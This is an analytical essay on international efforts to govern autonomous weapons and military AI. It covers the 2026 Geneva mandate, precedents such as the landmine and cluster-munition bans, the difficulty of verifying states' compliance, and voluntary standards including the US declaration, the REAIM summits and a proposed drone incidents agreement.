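Under the new mandate, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument that explains how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can comply. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". The experts will also consider whether those laws need further development. Their report must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and their chair will brief the parties at a meeting on 10–12 November.

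The experts can now draft the agreement itself instead of listing what it might contain. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could look half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward (reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

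The experts must also adopt their report by consensus, so a state that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028. Every government must judge the text to be no worse for it than having no text. Given states' present positions, the report will most likely be a careful restatement of existing law. That might help an army that wants to comply and does not know how, but it would not restrain one that sees an advantage in accepting fewer limits than its rivals.

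### Why block a treaty that you need not join?

A protocol would have bound the United States or Russia only if they ratified it, so a free-rider would have let the negotiations go ahead. Russia, for example, would have gained a military advantage if its neighbours had renounced autonomous weapons while it kept its own.

Governments must therefore have had some other reason for resisting. They may expect a treaty to set a standard by which voters, allies and courts would judge them even if they never joined. They may also worry that an ally that had joined might refuse to take part in certain joint operations or to supply parts. Some may believe that the rules would prevent weapons that spare civilians. All but the last of these explanations imply that a treaty could affect states outside it. Governments' resistance is indirect evidence of such an effect, since diplomats sometimes block proposals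 out of habit or to trade their consent for something else, but it bears on what supporters of a treaty should do next.

### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments have done this twice. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's third review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and states adopted a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

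About 160 states have joined the landmine ban, and more than 110 have joined the one on cluster munitions. Members of the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, though the number has since risen. Wars ended in several mined countries over those years, so the ban does not account for the whole decline.

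The treaties also seem to have influenced some countries and companies they don't bind. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after years of pressure from campaigners and investors. The United States has laid hardly any anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, though the mine ban can't be the only reason, because this restraint began before it.

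States have shown much less restraint in a large war. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved supplying anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving that treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty.

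All five countries border Russia. Barrett's theory explains their departure quite well. While an invasion seemed unlikely, they lost little by giving up mines, and they had the approval of other members. Once an invasion seemed possible, they stood to lose a lot by keeping the promise, and Russia, the rival whose restraint they needed, had never made it. Members far from any enemy have stayed, but their restraint matters least.

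A treaty on autonomous weapons would start from a weaker position than the ban on landmines did. Armies had used mines for decades and knew roughly what they were giving up, while autonomous weapons are still improving. A mine can also kill its owner's own citizens long after a war, which gives a state a selfish reason to ban it. A drone that crashes or runs out of power poses less of that danger. Supporters would gain a clear text and avoid the veto, but a country such as Japan would be accepting limits that China, Russia and North Korea had not. 日本時事新聞 uses this argument to defend Tokyo's preference for rules that include the major powers.

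The Geneva Protocol of 1925 suggests a compromise. It banned the use of poison gas in war, but many states joined on the condition that the ban would not protect an enemy that had not joined or had used gas first. A similar condition would let Finland renounce autonomous weapons that target people while remaining free to use them against Russia if Russia had not joined or had used them first. However, civilians would lose the ban's protection in the wars where armies are most likely to use such weapons. A treaty could limit this harm by making its ban on unpredictable weapons unconditional, since armies would give up little by accepting it, and allowing the condition only for its other bans.

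## Can states check each other's promises about military AI?

States have no reliable way to check how a rival's weapons use AI. They can already count large weapons and find large data centres, and within a few years they could probably check how rivals train the biggest AI models. But a ban that lapses once an enemy breaks it, like the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas, works only if the victim can tell when that happens. Soldiers usually know when someone has used gas against them, but they can't tell from watching a drone attack whether an operator approved it.

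### How likely must discovery be?

Consider a state that would gain 10 by secretly breaking a deal, and would lose 30 if its partner found out and the deal collapsed. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the state can expect cheating to bring it

*10 − 30 × p*

This is positive when *p* is below one third, so the state keeps its word only when the chance of getting caught is higher than that. If the state gained 25 from cheating, the chance would have to exceed 83 per cent. If it gained more than 30, even certain discovery would not deter it.

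Inspectors also need time. If they have a 10 per cent chance each year of noticing a violation, they have about a 34 per cent chance of catching a state that takes four years to build a banned weapon, which is just enough, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching one that takes a year.

False alarms make a deal harder to keep, because an honest state may suffer the penalty too. If inspectors wrongly accuse honest states 20 per cent of the time, an honest state loses 6 on average. The chance of catching a real cheat must then exceed 53 per cent for the deal to hold.

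### What an inspector cannot see in a drone

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No instrument detects autonomy this way. The difference between a fully autonomous weapon and one under complete human control can lie in software and be hard to detect (Kallenborn, 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

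Inspecting a drone's software would show only what it was running at the time. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for approval, then install a different program that night. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "software update problem". A treaty can't easily forbid updates, because armies have to update their drones whenever the enemy finds a new way to jam them. The paper also notes that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that it isn't hiding another version.

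Another problem is that what an inspector learns could help an enemy. To be sure that a drone won't attack without approval, an inspector would want to know how it recognises targets, receives orders and responds to a lost signal. An enemy who knew those things could hide from the drone, deceive it or jam it.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by letting the rival look everywhere, and both would save the cost of an arms race. It refuses because the rival could use what it saw in a war.

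A deal can therefore work only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would gain more from using what it has learned than from keeping the deal. Suppose that deterrence requires a chance of more than one third of catching a cheat, and that each military base the inspectors visit adds 5 percentage points to that chance and gives their government information worth 1 in a war. They must then visit seven bases, which yields information worth 7. If their government values the deal at only 5, it would rather use the information, so the host will not let the inspectors in. If a better instrument halved what they learned at each base without making cheating harder to detect, the information would be worth 3.5 and the deal could go ahead.

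Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could easily follow the building of a battleship. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies it had.

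In Iraq the same conflict contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and the offices of the service that protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow the government at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

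The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go. At one missile factory, they used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

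This evidence is fairly strong, because much of it comes from what officials told one another in private. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. They put these arms races at almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't measure how much of that arming better inspections could have prevented. The US government also wanted Saddam gone, so it is less certain than they suggest that perfect inspections would have prevented the war.

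Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. Drone software has all these traits, whereas a large data centre, like a battleship, is big, slow to build and hard to hide. They note that the interwar powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though the sacrifice might have been too great. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the same dilemma for dual-use technology in general in *Dual Use Deception*. A ban on every chip that could guide a drone would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would also cover the chips in phones and cars.

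### What could inspectors check?

| What to check | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numbers and types of platforms** | The size of a force and some limits of its hardware | The software | Yes for ships and large aircraft, hardly for small drones |
| **Software on a weapon** | Whether the weapon runs an approved AI model | Weapons that nobody declared | No |
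| **Records of human authorisation** | Whether someone approved a recorded attack | Unrecorded attacks, and how carefully the operator looked | The technology mostly does, an agreed system does not |
| **Tests and reviews** | Whether a state has a procedure | The results, and any secret exceptions | Partly, since some states publish their rules |
| **Large computing sites** | Where they are and, later, what runs on them | Small models, and what an army does with a finished model | Their location yes, their contents no |
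| **Reports by insiders** | Secret orders and programmes | Violations that few people know about | Yes, but unreliably |

Inspectors could count weapons at factories as well as bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites for especially powerful new weapons as highly feasible within two to four years. It names a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as the likely barriers, which Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts.

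A state could also show that its hardware limits what the AI can do. According to Harack and colleagues, an inspector could confirm either that the AI has no connection to the trigger or that the weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate by itself. The army could get round the first limit by having a computer at headquarters send the order to fire, but the weapon would then need a working radio link, which an enemy could jam. The second limit would probably weaken as programmers learned to run the same software on smaller chips. Both checks look technically possible, but almost any detail revealed about a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

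Checking the software itself would take equipment that nobody is known to have built. The two sides would test a model at a secure site and watch as engineers loaded it into the weapon. The weapon would then encrypt the model with a key that no other device had. Inspectors could later read the model's *fingerprint* without seeing the model itself. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors might also be able to recover it from wreckage. Harack and colleagues think this method could take several years to develop and may not work at all. Every update would also need a new check, perhaps during a war.

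### Records and wreckage

An article in Lawfare calls for a binding ban on autonomous weapons and suggests implementing it by requiring that an accountable human control each attack. This requirement is easier to check than a ban on owning the weapons, because a state can produce evidence that a person approved an attack but can hardly prove that it owns no autonomous weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a system of records that would supply this evidence.

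When an operator approved an attack, the weapon system would save the order, the time and the information on the operator's screen. It would send a fingerprint of that record, a code calculated from its contents, to the other side or to a neutral body. The army could send these fingerprints in daily batches to hide how many drones it was flying. After the war, inspectors could ask for the record of a particular attack and recalculate its fingerprint. If the army had changed the record, the new fingerprint would not match the one sent during the war.

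This system would need no speculative technology, though armies would have to reorganise how they handle data. It would have preserved what Maven displayed before the strike on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon would still have had to agree to release that record. A dishonest army could program its computers to record approvals that nobody gave, or leave some attacks unrecorded. Even a genuine approval does not show how long the operator looked at the target.

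Wreckage could reveal that some records are missing. If investigators found a drone at the site of an attack for which the army had no record, they would have good reason to suspect a violation. Kallenborn proposes this kind of check after the event, using drone forensics. But wreckage that shows a drone's capabilities may not show what it did in the attack. In Libya, UN investigators could only raise the possibility that a Kargu-2 had attacked people while it had no link to an operator.

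Reviews of new weapons are the easiest evidence of compliance for a state to disclose, and also the weakest. A rival can read in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 that autonomous weapons need senior approval, but it can't see how a particular weapon performed in tests. Harack and colleagues observe that diplomats now favour such indirect checks, in which each state uses its own review process and its own interpretation of the rules, and outsiders see very little.

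### Checking large training runs

Rules on training the largest AI models are easier to check because training uses chips that inspectors can count and electricity they can measure. Fujimoto and Benz are right, though, that nobody can measure a model's tendency to behave dangerously the way an inspector measures neutrons. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. States could declare these sites and open them to inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with 97 production facilities.

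*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into four checks. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

- The state trained and used its models in the way it declared. Inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and compare the results.
- The models, data and code follow the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test.
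- The declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did. If a site has 10,000 chips and the declared work needed only 7,000, inspectors would ask about the other 3,000.
- The state has no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably evade them. The methods that rely on people are ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

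If each of those three had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66 per cent chance. The three methods are unlikely to be fully independent, since a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

Harack and colleagues propose protecting secrets with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. A state would send fingerprints of its work as it went along and later bring the actual data to the centre, where a program would test the data against the rules and report only whether the state had complied. This would do for AI what the INF sensor did for missiles, but both sides would have to trust the building, the chips and the program, so it would make sense to develop these together. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data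 centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. Both estimates assume that states have the political will, which is harder to secure than the technical effort.

They rate the chance of checking rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on training would do little to make up for this. An army can train a model that recognises tanks on far fewer chips than Baker and colleagues consider. If power sensors at a site with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 2 per cent, they could miss the work of 2,000 chips. Even a large model that passes every test can be used both to help a soldier write a letter and to help him choose a target. Training rules are therefore most useful against dangers from the most capable models themselves, such as loss of control, and least useful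 against the careless use of ordinary ones.

### How much would insiders reveal?

A large violation needs many people, any of whom might talk. If 100 people know about one and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so within a year is about 63 per cent. If only five know, the chance is about 5 per cent. Insiders are therefore a better safeguard against a secret data centre than against a small team that removes the approval step from a drone's software.

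Chance has played a large part in past disclosures. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. The Soviet Union was better at hiding its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, yet the West had no detailed account from a senior insider until a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. With so many people involved, each person's chance of talking must have been far below 1 per cent a year.

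### Promises that nobody can check

The Soviet programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspection. According to Harack and colleagues, this was because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, and because defensive research looks so much like offensive research that inspectors would have had to examine civilian laboratories and their trade secrets. Members later tried to negotiate inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect such secrets.

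In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had promised not to develop biological weapons. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992. A promise about military AI could fail in the same way, with honest states giving up a weapon while a rival develops it in secret.

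The United States had its own reasons to keep the promise. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty. In one recollection that Harack and colleagues quote, he explained, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, so the United States expected to gain almost nothing from germ weapons. In the earlier calculation, a state that gains nothing by cheating keeps its word even if nobody can catch it. The Soviet Union cheated despite American restraint, but this did not make germ weapons any more useful to the United States.

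An unverified treaty can still be useful to states in that position. It gives them grounds to accuse a violator if evidence appears, and it may discourage countries that have not yet started a programme. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. But a government should not cut its defences just because a rival has signed.

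Before making a promise that nobody can check, a government can ask whether it would still keep the promise after learning that its rival had broken it. It would probably keep a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans, because a rival's reckless automation would not make its own any safer. It would probably also keep a promise not to use weapons whose behaviour its own commanders can't predict. A promise to give up autonomous drones that attack soldiers is different. If Russia secretly kept such drones and jammed the radio links that Finland's drones relied on, Russia could keep attacking with its drones after Finland's had become useless. Finland would have reason to make that promise only if it could detect Russian cheating in time to respond.

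## Can shared standards work without a binding treaty?

The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that the Geneva talks of November 2026 left open whether future rules on autonomous weapons will be binding. In the meantime, states can publish common voluntary standards. Such standards work well when nobody gains by departing from them, but poorly when following them takes time or money that a rival might save. Most of the standards proposed for military AI require one or the other.

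### When does a standard keep itself?

A shared radio code for uncrewed vessels is a coordination good, so it needs no inspectors or penalties. The same is true of an agreement on which officer to call when a drone strays over a border.

Testing a weapon for six months before using it is different, because the army alone bears the disadvantage of the delay, while its rival shares the benefit of fewer accidents. If the army's share of that benefit outweighs the disadvantage, it will test without any agreement. Otherwise, it has a reason to skip testing, even when both armies would be better off if both tested. A voluntary standard looks useless in either case.

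A published testing standard can still help an army that wants to test its systems but does not know how. For an army that is willing to test as long as its rivals do, credible evidence that they are testing could be enough. But a standard alone does little to influence an army that knows how to test and expects to gain by not testing.

Human oversight has the same problem, since waiting for an operator's approval slows an attack. So does legal review, in which lawyers check whether an army can lawfully use a new weapon. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to carry out such reviews, and the United States, which never ratified it, does so as a matter of policy. One review of a rifle may remain valid for decades, but AI software is updated so often that a serious review would have to be repeated frequently, which would slow down an army in the middle of a war.

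### The American declaration

The United States published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. The revised version contains ten measures, none of them legally binding. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence systems, and operators should have enough training to know when not to trust the system. Every system should have well-defined uses, be rigorously tested for them, and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch it off.

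Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain the declaration line by line. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop it. Its measures cover payroll software and systems that advise commanders as well as weapons, so it is much broader than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But Steene and Jenks illustrate senior oversight with the reviews already required by that directive. On senior oversight, the United States was therefore asking other states to do what it already did and gave up nothing itself.

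The declaration also calls for a system's data and design to be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Rivals therefore learn little that could reassure them.

The February version of the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version dropped it, which may have made the text easier to sign. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By the middle of the month, 45 had, but China was not among them. Analysts quoted in Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion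 than in limiting its military options.

The State Department hosted officials from 60 countries in March 2024, by which time 54 states had endorsed the declaration. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), they planned to divide the work among three groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain sharing the chairs. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), an American official named Johnson said states had to move from high-level principles to tests and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

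That work did not get far. The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The text still exists, but the endorsing states no longer have the meetings where they might have agreed on how to measure compliance.

### Three summits and a shrinking list

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands began in 2023. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend. Each summit has produced a non-binding text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the support for these texts.

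| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | Call to Action | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | Blueprint for Action | Over 60 | Yes | No |
| **A Coruña, February 2026** | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain. The figure of 45 comes from a later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

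Some delegates attributed the drop to tension between the United States and Europe, which they told Reuters had made their governments hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead.

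Brekelmans's explanation is probably the least important of the three for this text, because signing it requires so little of an army. Ukraine signed it while fighting a war in which it depends on drones. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on the Spanish list, and all four rely heavily on American protection. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that states unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Their explanation fits the pattern better, though none of the four is on record as giving this reason.

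The United States seems to object to the whole effort to set shared standards for military AI. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on the subject that it had previously supported. The resolution called only for three days of informal talks, but the United States said it risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American forces.

China's reasons for not signing are less clear. It had objected to the Seoul text mainly over a passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions, but the A Coruña text has no such passage and China still did not sign. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The official statement gave no reason for not signing. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing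 Daily, suggested that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in Western countries' lead. Jin also thought neither China nor the United States saw much value in commitments that nobody could verify.

The REAIM (2026) text is more detailed than the earlier two. It calls on states to test systems against defined uses, carry out legal reviews, train operators before deployment, and keep records that investigators can use after an accident. It also covers decision-support software, which it says should not replace human judgement. This includes targeting systems such as Maven, which the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva experts' text both leave out.

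However, the wording is weak, since states should only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. An army could consider an assessment, decide it had no time for one, and still comply with the text. RSIS points out that the drafters also left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help states that lack their own.

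Far more governments will vote for talks than will endorse even this text. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for the resolution that the United States opposed. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia adamantly opposed any binding measures. On 30 October, 171 states in the Assembly's First Committee backed a further resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026).

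### Rules for ships that meet at sea

Less demanding standards may be more effective. A *confidence-building measure* helps rivals tell an accident or an exercise from an attack, usually without limiting their weapons. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the model for most proposals for such measures on AI.

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies constantly shadowed and harassed each other, though neither government wanted an incident at sea to start a war. The American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

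The agreement required captains to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions and to stay well clear of ships launching aircraft. It barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at the bridge. They had to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together and give three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Officers from both sides also met once a year to review incidents, and it was easier to admit a mistake because they met quietly.

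The agreement was legally binding, so it is not an example of a purely voluntary rule, but it had no inspectors or penalties. It relied on captains being able to see a violation as it happened and reply in kind, and on the danger that reckless sailing posed to both ships. American naval officials reported far fewer serious incidents afterwards. Better relations between the two countries in the early 1970s may explain part of the drop, but the number was still low in the mid-1980s, when relations were bad again.

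The rules did not help when one side collided on purpose, because a signal book could not settle the dispute behind the collision. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Americans claimed a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters and the Soviet Union denied it.

### An incidents agreement for drones

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. Encounters with uncrewed craft have caused trouble both before and since. A Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring the drone down in the water.

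The table adapts the 1972 rules to uncrewed vehicles.

| Rule in 1972 | Possible rule for uncrewed vehicles | Why a state might break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not simulate attacks** | Do not send drones on attack runs at another state's ships | To harass or frighten |
| **Use agreed signals** | Mark the vehicle as uncrewed and show how to reach its operator | To hide it, or to make rivals think someone is on board |
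| **Give notice of dangerous activity** | Announce where and when autonomous vehicles will exercise | To conceal preparations for an attack |
| **Report collisions** | Report malfunctions quickly, without describing the software | To hide a weakness, or to pass off an attack as a fault |
| **Meet every year** | Have officers review recorded encounters | Few reasons, apart from political quarrels |

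Such an agreement would avoid the hardest problem in checking military AI, which is verifying how the software works, because it concerns what a drone does. If drones must stay 500 metres from a crewed warship, the ship's radar can show whether one came closer, whatever software it was running.

The 1972 agreement could leave a lot to seamanship because each bridge had an experienced officer, but a drone needs the rule written into its program as a number. When two drones meet, programs that each respond sensibly to a human crew might respond to each other in a way that neither side's engineers had tested. Someone also has to be able to answer the radio for the drone.

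Marking drones as uncrewed is inexpensive, but it carries a risk that a radio code for ordinary ships doesn't, because a rival that knows nobody is aboard may be readier to shoot. Knowing that nobody was aboard can also calm a crisis afterwards. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be a proportionate response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A state may therefore prefer to leave its drones unmarked until something happens to one of them, and a marking rule would need some reciprocity to hold. In wartime it would probably lapse, since a mark also helps the enemy aim.

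Experience at sea gives some evidence of how a voluntary code works between the United States and China. In 2014 Pacific navies, including both of theirs, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which has no legal force. American commanders have said that Chinese crews often use its signals. But in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS Decatur near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The shared signals stayed in use because both crews need them, but the code's request to keep a safe distance failed where China wanted the American ship to leave. Chinese officials also suspect that safety rules mainly make it more comfortable for American ships to operate near their coast, much as seat belts are said to encourage careless driving.

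### Notice of exercises and exchange of tests

States have a longer record of announcing military exercises on land. The Vienna Document, which European states, the United States and Canada first adopted in 1990, calls for 42 days' notice of exercises above a certain size. It is politically but not legally binding. The equivalent for AI would be to announce, for example, that 200 drones will practise flying as a swarm off a certain coast on a given date. A neighbour's warning software, and the officers who monitor it, would then be less likely to mistake the swarm for an attack.

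Notice of military activities reveals a little about an army's plans, so states stop giving it when they have something to hide. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks. Its failure to answer was a kind of warning, but the document did not restrain a government that had decided to go to war.

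Exchanging test methods can help an army that does not know how to test. Many states seem to be in this position. In 2024, 73 states sent the UN Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. When the Secretary-General asked about other military AI the next year, only 31 replied. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on other military AI than on autonomous weapons.

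States and experts are already exchanging some information. At a closed meeting in A Coruña, experts heard from France, Britain, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia about their experience (HCSS, 2026). Also in A Coruña, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, discussed confidence-building measures with scholars from Tsinghua University, who hold unofficial talks with Americans (UNIDIR, 2026). The REAIM text encourages states to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments "where consistent with national security". It does not call for sharing test results, which a nervous rival would most want to see. It also does not set up a channel for reporting accidents, though it encourages states to consider arrangements for talking in a crisis. The United States and China have planned their own incident channel.

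### What have NATO's allies done with their principles?

Voluntary standards for testing and oversight should have the best chance of working in NATO. Its members don't expect to fight each other, so none gains an advantage over another by skipping tests. They also share battlefields, so one ally's faulty system can kill another's troops, as a US Patriot battery did in 2003 when it shot down a British jet.

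In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means roughly that people can notice when a system acts in unintended ways and switch it off. Steene and Jenks note that the American declaration's measure on bias comes from an earlier Pentagon principle and is very similar to NATO's.

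NATO has been slower to turn its six principles into tests. It created a review board in 2022 and gave it until the end of 2023 to develop a certification standard. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide system for testing AI as something to build. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its own command. It has published little about how it judged that system against the principles, so outsiders can't tell whether the principles affected the purchase.

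The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. Most of the A Coruña text's provisions for armies follow from principles NATO had already adopted, so its content can hardly explain why the other eight members, including the United States, are missing.

NATO also has common technical standards for the electronic signals that allied aircraft use to identify themselves to each other's air defences. These standards are expensive to meet, but allies have followed them for decades because an ally that ignores them endangers its own crews first. A pilot whose transponder doesn't match may be shot down. A poorly tested targeting program mostly endangers other people, and even close allies have moved slowly on shared standards for testing such programs.

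### Do voluntary rules change what armies do?

Supporters of voluntary texts say that such texts build habits. In their account, a state that endorses a principle has to appoint someone to deal with it. That official writes a procedure, the procedure ends up in contracts, and suppliers start to test their products because the contracts require it. Over time, other governments come to expect this and ask questions when it doesn't happen. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called the American declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus that would make military AI safer and more stable.

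Common wording spread from the Pentagon to NATO and then to more than 50 states, and states kept talking at the UN after the United States lost interest. Both facts support the first step in that account. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which contracts and weapons change.

Sceptics reply that states sign up to what they already do and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The United States is their best example. It wrote the declaration to match its own policy, so signing required little change. When that policy changed, it turned away from the declaration, despite having led 53 other states into it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security, and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that a memo from Defense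 Secretary Pete Hegseth that month included orders for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI.

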